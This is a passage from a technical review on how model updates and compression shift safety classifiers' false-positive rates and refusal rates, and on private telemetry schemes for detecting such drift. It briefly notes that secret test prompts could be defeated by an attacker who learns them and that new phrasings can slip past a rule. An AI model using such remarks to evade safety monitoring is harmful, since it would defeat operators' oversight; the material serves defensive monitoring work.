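The last row is the dangerous case because the rule caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. The share of harmless prompts it flagged also fell, to about 0.06%. One case cannot show how common such failures are. In a variant that used the activations at the end of the prompt instead of their average over the prompt, no comparison in the second group failed closed, and two that had not failed open before now did. That variant also used a new layer for the probe, so the cause of the difference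 is unclear.

The two groups differ in prompt format as well as in the kind of update, so the results don't show that turning a base model into an assistant is especially risky. The second group is probably closer to what happens on phones, where an operator would usually replace one assistant with another.

Updates meant to improve safety may disturb a safety rule the most. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model on each of three datasets, two for safety and one of general instructions. The error in the share of harmless prompts flagged, measured on a logarithmic scale, was five to seven times as large after training on either safety dataset as after training on general instructions. They ran each kind of training only once, so this result could vary between runs.

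### Why a ranking score misses the fault

The last column of the table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one.

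The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. An update then adds 2 to every score. The harmful prompts still score highest, so the AUROC stays at 1. But two of the three harmless prompts now score 4 and 5, which is above the threshold.

The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons. An earlier benchmark defines a probe as out of date if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. By that standard, none of the 18 probes was out of date.

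### Checks that use stored harmless prompts

The operator can estimate the damage without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold and scoring them again with the new model. Let T be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The estimated-rate check calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

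where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The top line estimates the share of harmless prompts above the threshold now, and the bottom line estimates the share before. The check averages G over the five probes and raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of a normal distribution. If the update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean and the estimated share is 3.4%, so G is 3.4. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 20%, G is 2.6.

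Changes in the mean and the spread both matter in practice. For 63 cases from the second group, the new mean and spread together accounted for the change in the flagged share to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the mean alone. In the 22 cases where the share had moved appreciably, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%.

To compare how well the checks detected damage, Shire and Kim tested probes at many layers of the models in the first group, which gave 156 cases. They counted a case as damaged if the share of harmless prompts flagged had at least doubled or halved. On an average split, about 103 cases were damaged.

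| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated rate, G | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC check flagged only two cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged the most damaged cases, but also nearly half of the undamaged ones, because it responds to a change anywhere in the distribution. If low scores on harmless prompts fall further, the test can raise an alarm even though no prompt has crossed the threshold. Tests for shifts in inputs have the same weakness.

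The rule was damaged in two thirds of these cases, and false alarms would matter more if damage were rarer. If one update in ten damaged the rule and the detection rates stayed the same, about half of the alarms from the estimated-rate check would be real, compared with 19% of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Many of the 156 cases are layers of the same model, so they are weaker evidence than 156 separate updates would be.

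### Resetting the threshold

The operator can repair the rule by scoring 1,000 of the same stored prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold that at most 1% of them reach. In the nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the average share of other harmless prompts flagged back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The operator can do this before release and ship the new threshold with the new model.

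The reset corrects only the rate at which the rule flags harmless prompts. After the largest failure, the rule caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. It reached the 79% in the table only because it was also flagging 15% of harmless prompts. If the stored prompts don't resemble the harmless requests that the operator wants to protect, the new threshold will be wrong for real users.

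### What the block rate shows

Telemetry does not give the two rates in these experiments separately. An operator that counts blocked requests sees only the block rate, which mixes the true-positive rate, r, for harmful requests with the false-positive rate, f, for harmless ones:

block rate = harmful share × true-positive rate + harmless share × false-positive rate

The next table applies the identity to the two extreme Mistral updates, treating every flagged prompt as a blocked request. The last two rows cover the case where harmful requests become more common.

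| Situation | Harmful share | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Block rate | Harmful requests let through, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stricter update | 1% | 39.6% | 1.01% | 1.4% | 6,000 |
| After it | 1% | 79.1% | 15.12% | 16% | 2,100 |
| Before the more permissive update | 1% | 73.8% | 1% | 1.7% | 2,600 |
| After it | 1% | 36.5% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 6,400 |
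| After it, with more harmful requests | 4.6% | 36.5% | 0.06% | 1.7% | 29,000 |
| No update, with more harmful requests | 4.6% | 73.8% | 1% | 4.3% | 12,000 |

Any working telemetry would detect the jump to 16%. The fall to 0.4% is smaller, but 100,000 phones reporting one request each would usually reveal it in a day, even under local privacy at ε = 1. The alarm must trigger on falls as well as rises. An operator could mistake the fall for good news, because about 70% of it comes from harmless requests that the rule no longer blocks.

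The fifth row shows a worse case, in which harmful requests grow to 4.6% of traffic while the rule weakens, and the block rate stays at 1.7%. The number of harmful requests that get through rises elevenfold, but no alarm based on the block rate can detect this, whatever its threshold or privacy budget. The two changes might well happen together, for instance if users learn that the rule has become easier to get past.

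The opposite kind of masking is limited when harmful requests are rare. Even if harmful requests disappeared, the block rate after the stricter update would still be 15%.

Shire and Kim tested a repair that sets the new threshold so that the rule flags the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. Using it is the same mistake as trusting the block rate. The repair worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, it raised the threshold too far, and on the main dataset the rule caught only 20% to 23% of harmful prompts.

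### Compression and refusals

Many safety rules are learned by the model itself as refusals of harmful requests, and compressing the model can change these refusals. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a phone or laptop usually runs a 4-bit copy of a chat model, while developers test the original.

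Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report the most relevant measurements for phones in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the estimated refusal rate fell from 63.6% to 60.0%, and the rate of harmful compliance rose from 28.0% to 30.6%. At 8 bits, the models refused slightly more often.

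The direction of the 4-bit change is better established than its size. A detector that looked for typical refusal phrases gave the higher estimate of the fall in refusals, 4.7 points, because it missed some refusals that people recognised. The lower estimate, 3.6 points, uses human labels for only 90 responses to harmful requests. It also assumes that people would call the same share of responses refusals at every precision, among responses that the automated tools classify alike. The rise in harmful compliance depends on a similar assumption, and could disappear if that assumption is off by only 2.6 points.

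Averages also hide large differences between models. At 4 bits, the refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous hardly changed on average, but it rose by 22 points in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and fell by 15 points in one with 1.5 billion.

Other studies find little or no loss. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 313 harmful prompts, and it refused about 96% of them at every precision. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that compression systematically weakens refusals, but its figures do not support this for quantization. At 4 bits, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters switched from refusing to complying on 5 of 100 harmful prompts. The outcome changed for 21 prompts in total, so the model must have switched from complying to refusing on the other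 16.

The table gives the net change in the refusal rate for harmful requests, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more refusals.

| Work | Model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Average of eight models, up to 1.7B | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B | −3.2 | +2.0 |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | +1.9 | +2.2 |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | 0.0 | +0.4 |
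| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | +8 | +11 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | 0 | −3 |
| Li and colleagues | Phi 3.5 mini, 3.8B | −4 | +2 |

The last three rows are the least reliable because they rest on 100 prompts each and on a detector that counts any reply containing a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal. The same study also tested pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. Removing 20% of the weights made the small Llama model stop refusing 14 prompts and start refusing 10 others.

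Kaya's experiments help explain why the results differ. At 4 bits, one of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters became easier to push into harmful replies, another complied with fewer disguised harmful requests, and the third showed no significant change. Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These had almost no effect on average, so the direction of a change depends on the particular errors. Another 4-bit format left both of the affected models unchanged. An operator therefore cannot tell from the number of bits whether a build is safe, and needs to compare each build with the original.

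Extreme compression has more predictable effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested larger models and reduced the number of bits only in the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters refused 72.8% of harmful prompts with its original cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache.

Compression can even strengthen refusals if the developer tunes it for that purpose. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) started with a Llama model that had lost many of its refusals in fine-tuning. The 8-bit version cut the average rate of harmful replies from 37% to 8%.

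### Batching

Servers often process several requests together in a batch, which can slightly change how calculations are rounded. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions. In three small models, the automated safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for questions that tested ability. Manual review found real changes in behaviour in only about 0.16% of the safety cases. Across 15 models the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to change overall than labels for ability questions.

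The effect can be larger in 8-bit models. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of 520 harmful requests for one 8-bit model, 35 refusal labels changed, compared with only one at 16 bits. In the 8-bit model, 15 responses were labeled refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the new order, so the overall refusal rate barely changed.

A laboratory that evaluates a model in batches may get different answers to individual prompts than a phone that runs the same model one request at a time. Kadadekar found that this variation can be removed. On 55 prompts chosen because their labels had changed before, the standard software changed 22 labels again, while a version designed to give the same result in any batch changed none.

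Effects of this size are too small for ordinary telemetry to detect. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and the model refuses about 1% of harmless ones. If the refusal rate for harmful requests then falls from 63.6% to 60.0%, there are 36 fewer refusals per 100,000 requests, but the total number of refusals varies by about 40 by chance, even before any privacy noise is added.

### Test prompts on the phone

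The operator can use fixed test prompts to detect such changes and to distinguish changes in the rule from changes in the requests. The operator ships, say, 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with the safety rule. After each update, the phone runs them while idle and counts how many of each kind the rule blocks. These counts estimate f and r directly.

If the counts change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while the block rate moves, the users' requests have probably changed. When both move, the operator can solve the identity for the harmful share, q:

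q = (b − f) / (r − f)

where b is the block rate. Abbas and colleagues note that epidemiologists have long used this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the masked case above, the test prompts give r = 36.5% and f = 0.06%. With b still at 1.7%, the formula gives q = 4.6%, which reveals both the weaker rule and the growth in harmful requests.

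The estimate is sensitive to small errors in f when harmful requests are rare. Before the permissive update, the true values give q = 1%. If the test prompts give an f of 0.8% or 1.2% instead of 1%, the estimate becomes 1.3% or 0.7%.

Test prompts need little privacy budget because the phone would send the same counts whatever the owner typed. The report can still reveal that the phone took part and which software or chip it has, so some protection is sensible.

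One noisy bit per phone is enough to detect a widespread fault after an update. Each phone reports whether its counts differ from the expected counts by more than a set margin. With 100,000 phones and randomised response at ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,200 phones. A fault on every phone would be about 30 times that, and a fault on one phone in ten would be about three times. Each phone needs to report only once per update, so twelve updates a year add up to ε = 1.2 under basic composition, far less than daily reports would.

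Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. After the permissive update, the rule would block about 37 of 100 harmful prompts instead of 74, a much larger drop than chance would explain. Detecting a fall of 3.6 points, like the average effect of 4-bit compression, would take about 800 harmful prompts for a 90% chance of success if the outcome changed on 10% of them. The margin should apply to the total count, because 8-bit copies can answer many individual prompts differently while refusing at the same overall rate.

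The operator can first run the same test in a laboratory on every build it plans to release, without using any privacy budget. Running the test on phones also checks what users actually received, and can catch phones that combine a new model with an old threshold, or chips whose arithmetic differs from the laboratory's.

The operator must also keep the prompts secret and protect them from tampering, since an attacker who knows or controls them may be able to defeat the check. Even then, the prompts test the rule only on the kinds of request they include. If people find a new way of phrasing harmful requests that gets past the rule, r falls for real traffic but not for the test prompts, and the formula underestimates the harmful share. The operator therefore has to keep adding new prompts while keeping enough old ones to compare one update with the next.

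## Private telemetry in deployed systems

Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta collect noisy statistics from very large numbers of devices. Their publications explain the privacy methods in detail and sometimes report what the data revealed about users, but contain little about monitoring for faults.

### Microsoft's stored answers

Microsoft began collecting app usage from Windows 10 under local privacy in 2017, starting with users who test early versions. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe the method. Every six hours, each computer reports how long its user spent in an app, using a single bit. If x is the time spent and m is the longest possible time, the computer sends a 1 with probability

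1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the probability that a device sends a 1 rises from 27% for an unused app to 73% for one in constant use. Usage over six hours cannot exceed 21,600 seconds, so it needs no separate clipping bound. The server corrects the average of the bits as it would for randomised response.

If computers drew fresh noise for every report, four reports a day at ε = 1 would add up to ε = 1,460 in a year under basic composition. The operator could also average one computer's bits to work out its owner's usual habits. Microsoft limits this with memoisation, in which a device stores its noisy answers and reuses them. The technique comes from RAPPOR, an earlier Google system. Microsoft's version has five steps:

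1. At setup, the computer divides the range from 0 to m into intervals of width s. For each endpoint, it draws one noisy bit with the formula above and stores it.
2. It also draws a secret random offset between 0 and s.
3. For each report, it adds the offset to the time spent. If the sum reaches the upper end of the interval that contains the true value, the computer rounds up to that end. Otherwise it rounds down.
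4. It looks up the stored bit for the rounded value.
5. It flips this bit with probability 0.2, using fresh randomness each time, and sends the result.

If s equals m, the largest width that Ding and colleagues suggest, the computer stores only two bits, one for no use and one for constant use. Someone who uses the app for an hour in every window always gets the same rounded value and therefore the same stored bit. After thousands of reports, the operator can average out the random flips and learn that bit, but the bit is itself a single noisy answer at ε = 1.

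The privacy guarantee weakens when a user's habits change. Among users whose rounded values change at the same times, the privacy loss is at most ε times the number of different rounded values. The operator can also distinguish users whose answers change from those whose answers stay constant, so Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoisation violates differential privacy. The flips in step 5 only obscure when the answers changed. In 31 days of data from 3 million users, more than 2 million kept the same rounded value throughout for each of two apps. Between 1% and 5% of users, depending on s, had a pattern that at most one other user shared.

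Ding and colleagues give the privacy loss as ε = 0.686 for one report after the flips, and 1.672 for one round of reports on all apps. Their formulas give 0.57 and 1.34 for these settings, so the published figures seem to overstate the loss.

Memoisation protects people with steady habits by repeating the same stored answers, but this can also hide small drifts. Suppose s = m and everyone's use of an app rises by one minute per window. Only one computer in 360 has an offset that moves it to its other stored bit, and at ε = 1 the two stored bits are identical on 39% of computers. In a group of 100 computers, there is an 84% chance that no computer's answer changes. If each report had fresh noise, the operator could collect more reports until the change stood out, but memoised reports repeat the same answers unless people's use also varies from window to window.

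A large fleet is less affected because every computer has its own offset. Among a million computers, the extra minute makes about 2,800 switch to their other stored bit. If all computers rounded to the same fixed points instead, the whole fleet could drift within one interval without changing any answer. Ding and colleagues prove that rounding with separate offsets leaves the error bound for the estimated mean unchanged in any one round. Comparing two periods on the same computers cancels most of the stored noise, but the noise returns when people replace their computers.

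### Apple's counts and synthetic emails

Apple's first system also adds noise on the device, but it counts items instead of averaging times. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in 2017, a phone reports an emoji in three steps:

1. It picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each function assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions.
2. It writes a one-hot report with a 1 in the emoji's position, then flips each of the 1,024 bits as in the locally private two-sample test. At ε = 4, the probability of a flip is 12%.
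3. It sends the list and the number of the hash function, without a device identifier.

The server corrects for the flips and averages over the hash functions, since emoji that may share a position under one function rarely share one under many. For websites that make Safari use too much memory or energy, a phone sends only one noisy bit, also at ε = 4, and the server estimates counts for 250,000 web domains.

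The privacy unit is one event, such as typing one emoji, so a person's total privacy loss depends on how many events the phone reports. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* limits reports on energy-draining websites to two a day, so the daily loss can reach 8 if each report uses the full ε = 4. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), an outside audit of an earlier version's code, found a loss of 1 or 2 per item, but the system allowed up to 16 a day across four uses and renewed the allowance daily. At ε = 16, e^ε is nearly 9 million, so this bound alone guarantees almost no privacy. Apple also discards IP addresses and any links between records, which gives users some protection not included in these figures.

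Apple states that the system scales to hundreds of millions of users. Apple used it to learn which emoji were popular in different languages and to find new words, including names in the news such as "Mayweather". It also found that video, shopping and news sites were the most common types of site with heavy resource use.

Apple's list of new words came close to revealing a fault, because it included "lov" and "th", common words without their last letter. Apple explains that users accidentally tap the leftmost suggestion above the keyboard, which contains the text typed so far, typing a space instead of the next letter. Apple does not report when the problem began or whether an update caused it, so the result is not evidence that the system can detect a regression.

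For Apple Intelligence, its newer set of AI features, Apple has extended this approach to longer text. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple describes how it learns what people's emails are like without collecting them:

1. Apple uses a language model to write many synthetic emails on different topics. For each one it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length.
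2. It sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic email closest to them.
4. The device reports its choice under differential privacy, and Apple learns which synthetic emails devices choose most often.
5. Apple can write variations on the popular ones, for instance by replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process.

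Apple uses the resulting emails to train and test its models. It uses a simpler method to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji. It polls devices on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

An operator could adapt the email method to detect covariate shift by watching whether the most popular choices change. It could also use the synthetic emails to update a set of test prompts. However, each device has to choose from the candidates it receives. If a new kind of scam email resembles none of them, devices will match it to the closest one, and the operator may see only a small rise in an unrelated category.

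Apple's description of these methods does not state ε, the privacy unit or the number of devices. An Apple privacy notice dated September 14, 2026 says the company may collect trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes, but only from users who have agreed to share device analytics.

### Hiding events from someone who has the device

Feldman and colleagues at Apple use the term local pan-privacy for hiding a device's unsent counts from an intruder, such as the next person to use a library computer. They assume that the intruder can inspect the device's memory before and after every update, but not during one, and that the device sends a single message after T time steps. The guarantee covers everything that happened on the device during those steps.

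Under these assumptions, the noise that hides events also makes the telemetry less useful. The device must add noise at every step because its memory must not reveal whether an event has just occurred. Feldman and colleagues prove that the final message can then contain no more information than T separate randomised-response bits. If the event happened once, the other T − 1 bits are only noise.

For example, suppose a phone checks every ten minutes for a day whether the safety rule has blocked something, so T = 144. At ε = 1, a phone on which nothing happened still produces about 39 false "yes" bits, with a standard deviation of 5.3. One real event raises the expected count by only 0.46. When the server estimates how many of 10,000 phones had an event, the standard deviation is about 1,150 phones. This is √T = 12 times the standard deviation of 96 that would result if each phone added noise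 only once, at the end of the day. For large T, no method that relies on noise alone can do fundamentally better, even if each phone has at most one event. The problem is easier if the intruder looks only once.

Encryption lets a device record whether an event occurred without revealing it to an intruder who reads the device's storage. The device starts with an encrypted 0 that only the server can decrypt. When the event occurs, the device replaces the stored value with an encrypted 1. At every other step, it re-randomises the encryption without changing the underlying bit, so an intruder cannot tell the two actions apart. At the end of the period, the device sends the server either the stored value or an encrypted random bit, which has the same effect as randomised response.

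The error is then about the same as under ordinary local privacy. This solution assumes that the intruder cannot break the encryption and does not work with the server. Feldman and colleagues also prove that any accurate method with this protection requires public-key encryption. Their work is theoretical and includes no deployment.

### Google's analytics in protected hardware

Google has moved much of the noise it adds for privacy from phones to protected processors on servers, partly because it was difficult to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard, when the noise was added on each phone. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) reports the earlier method's guarantee for US English, after anonymous aggregation, as ε = 0.315 with δ = 10^−10. However, InfoQ (2025) reports that this method took weeks to process updates, especially in languages with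 fewer users.

Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced the replacement in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. According to InfoQ, the new system processed 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Finding words a model does not know is one way to detect covariate shift, so this is evidence that private telemetry can reveal real changes in a model's inputs. It does not give a miss rate, which would require a list of all the words the system should have found.

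In October 2025, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced a use of the same hardware to study AI features. The first published example sorts transcripts from Recorder, a voice-recording app. It uses the encrypted uploads, access policies and key service of Cheu and colleagues. Before uploading a transcript, the phone checks that the public log lists both the key service's software and the policy. The processing then has three steps:

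1. Inside a protected processor, Google's Gemma 3 language model, in a version with 4 billion parameters, reads one transcript and assigns it to a topic. The program resets the model before it reads the next transcript.
2. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, counts the topics and adds noise.
3. Google receives only the noisy counts.

Anyone can rebuild the programs from their public source code and check that they match the log. This proves which programs can process the data, if the hardware works as intended. Keys also expire, after which nobody can decrypt the old uploads.

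The policy lets Google change the language model's instructions, because they cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. But if Google rewrites the instructions or installs a newer model, more transcripts may count as business meetings even if people's recordings have not changed. An operator that uses such counts to detect drift should therefore record the version of the language model and its instructions with every result, and run old and new versions on the same test transcripts.

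*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), a set of slides from Google, gives a guarantee of ε = 1 per user for discovering which topics occur. A per-user guarantee is stronger than one that covers a single upload. Tandon also reports that production runs process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and that there are known attacks on current protected hardware. Neither Tandon nor Cheu and colleagues say how many Recorder users take part.

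In a newer project, Google is working with the team behind Android's SafetyCore, a service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova (2026), who describe the project in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, list "Is the model drifting?" among the questions that operators need to answer. The project adds a layer of encryption so that a successful attack on the hardware would not expose individual reports. Each phone sends one encrypted message, the server adds the messages without decrypting them, and small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt only the noisy total.

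Google wants to use these totals to measure the true-positive rate of SafetyCore's classifiers and adjust their thresholds. Calculating this rate from alert counts requires correct labels, including labels for harmful content that the classifier missed. Gascón and Raykova mention data on the tools' effectiveness but do not explain where the labels come from. They also do not report ε, the number of devices or error rates.

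### Keyboard models and device coverage

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues published measurements from a related system that trains Gboard's language models. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and protected servers train the models later. In the older system, the server selected groups of phones, and each phone computed a model update during a training round.

The change increased the number of phones that contributed. While the older system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning they were charging on Wi-Fi with enough battery. Of these, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

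Collecting the data first also reduces the noise, because the server can plan when to use each phone's data. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system used a phone's data in up to eight rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new system used it in at most three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This cut the noise required for the same level of privacy by almost half.

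Daly and colleagues then compared a new English model with the existing one in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had stronger privacy, with the privacy parameter ρ falling from 0.641 to 0.215. With δ at 10^−10, the standard conversion gives a drop in ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same, although Daly and colleagues describe their new models in general as more accurate.

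The live test is also a good way to catch regressions that an update causes. Both groups use their phones over the same period, so holidays and news events affect them equally, and a difference between the groups suggests that the model is the cause. The test cannot reveal later drift that harms both models equally.

### Meta's comparison with exact data

Meta has published the most useful measurements of accuracy. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Meta's system on nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones reported how many network requests they made and how long the requests took. For the test, Meta also stored the same data in an ordinary database so the researchers could compare the private results with the exact ones.

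Error was measured by total variation distance, with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−8 for each central release. For a 51-bin histogram of network delays, local privacy gave an error of about 0.02, which did not shrink as more phones reported. Adding noise inside protected hardware gave a histogram almost indistinguishable from one without noise. In a third method, phones decide at random whether to take part and the server removes small bins. This third method also had a much lower error than local privacy, but it worked less well on hourly data, which had fewer events.

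An error of 0.02 could easily hide a shift of 0.01, though not one of 0.10 like that in the ten-bin confidence example. The last bin also groups all delays above 500 milliseconds, so the histogram would not show a rise in delay from 600 to 900 milliseconds.

Reports take time to arrive because phones check in at random times. After 16 hours the system had collected about 85% of the data, after 24 hours 90%, and after four days just over 96%. Phones with faster connections reported slightly sooner. This wait adds to the detection delay. In the example with 10,000 reports a day, DP-CUSUM at its best privacy setting needed about 0.6 days of reports to detect a doubled block rate, so collecting the reports could take longer than detecting the change.

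Meta sets a separate privacy budget for each query and tries to stop analysts from repeatedly querying the same data. Srinivas and colleagues report that the system can run about 100 queries at once. If one phone answered all of them at ε = 1, basic composition would give a total ε of about 100 in a day. Srinivas and colleagues expect later versions to track the total more strictly.

### What the companies have published

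The table gives the main settings of each system. "Not stated" means that the publications described here give no figure.

| System | Privacy unit | ε | Limit or encoding | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, app usage | One round of reports, with a weaker guarantee over time | 1.672 for all apps | One bit per app | Millions of devices |
| Apple, emoji and websites | One event | 4 | Hashed reports with a daily limit | Hundreds of millions of users |
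| Apple Intelligence, emails | Not stated | Not stated | Choice of the closest synthetic email | Not stated |
| Google, Recorder topics | One upload, or one user in later slides | 1 for discovering topics, otherwise not stated | Automatically tuned limits | Up to about 100,000 inputs per batch |
| Google, keyboard models | One device | About 4.7 (ρ = 0.215) | Not stated | 17.8 million uploads for Japanese |
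| Google, SafetyCore | Not stated | Not stated | Encrypted sums | Not stated |
| Meta, network statistics | Not precisely defined | 1 per release | Histograms | Nearly 100 million phones |

The ε values are not directly comparable. Apple's ε of 4 applies to one event, with noise added on the phone, while the 4.7 for Google's keyboard applies to all the data that one device contributes to training. Apple's figure is lower, but its guarantee can be much weaker for someone who types many emoji.

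These systems show that companies can collect private statistics from millions of phones, and that central noise adds little error at that scale. None of the publications gives an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate, and none describes a drift that set off an alarm or a regression that the system missed. Apple found its truncated words and Google found its new Indonesian words by searching for popular items, not by testing for change.

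Operators could measure these error rates without waiting for a real fault. To measure false alarms, they could compare two randomly chosen groups of phones running the same software each day and count any alarm as false. If no alarm occurred in 365 independent daily comparisons, the false-alarm rate would probably be below about 0.8% a day. To measure misses, they could have a random group of phones alter their reports to imitate a known fault, such as a doubled block rate, and record how often and how quickly the alarm sounds. This tests clipping, noise, late reports and the alarm threshold together without changing the safety rule.

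### Phones that never report

Even a perfect detector can only find changes on phones that send telemetry. Apple collects analytics only from users who opt in, while Google lets people opt out of training its keyboard models. Suppose 20% of users opt in and their block rate stays at 1%, while everyone else's rises from 1% to 2.25%. The fleet's rate doubles to 2%, but the telemetry does not show the increase.

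A stable difference between participants and other users affects both periods equally, so it matters less for detecting drift than a change in who participates. Suppose the block rate is 1% for participants and 2% for other users. If other users join until half of the reports come from them, the reported rate rises to 1.5%, even though nobody's phone behaves differently. A new collection system could have the same effect. When Google's keyboard project grew from 8.5 million contributing devices to 17.8 million, the average device in the data may have changed too. Running the old and new systems side by side for a while would show how much of a change in the reported rate comes from the switch.

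Availability creates a similar bias. Daly and colleagues note that the older Google system was more likely to select phones that were available often, or at times when few others were. In Meta's test, almost 4% of the data had not arrived after four days. If the block rate rose from 1% to 26% on a missing 4% of phones and stayed at 1% elsewhere, the fleet's rate would double without changing any report the server had received.

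A faulty update that drains the battery or breaks the network connection may stop the affected phones from reporting, so the remaining reports come mainly from healthy phones. The operator should therefore monitor the number of reports as well as their contents, ideally for each phone model and software version. If 10,000 phones download an update and the number of reports falls from the usual 8,500 to 6,000, something is probably wrong even if the reported block rate has not changed.

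Weighting the reports to match the fleet's mix of regions and phone models can correct part of the bias from users who don't share telemetry. The weighting works only if participants resemble non-participants within each group, which the operator cannot check from telemetry alone. A paid panel of volunteers or company-owned test phones could provide some outside evidence, although neither is a random sample of the fleet.
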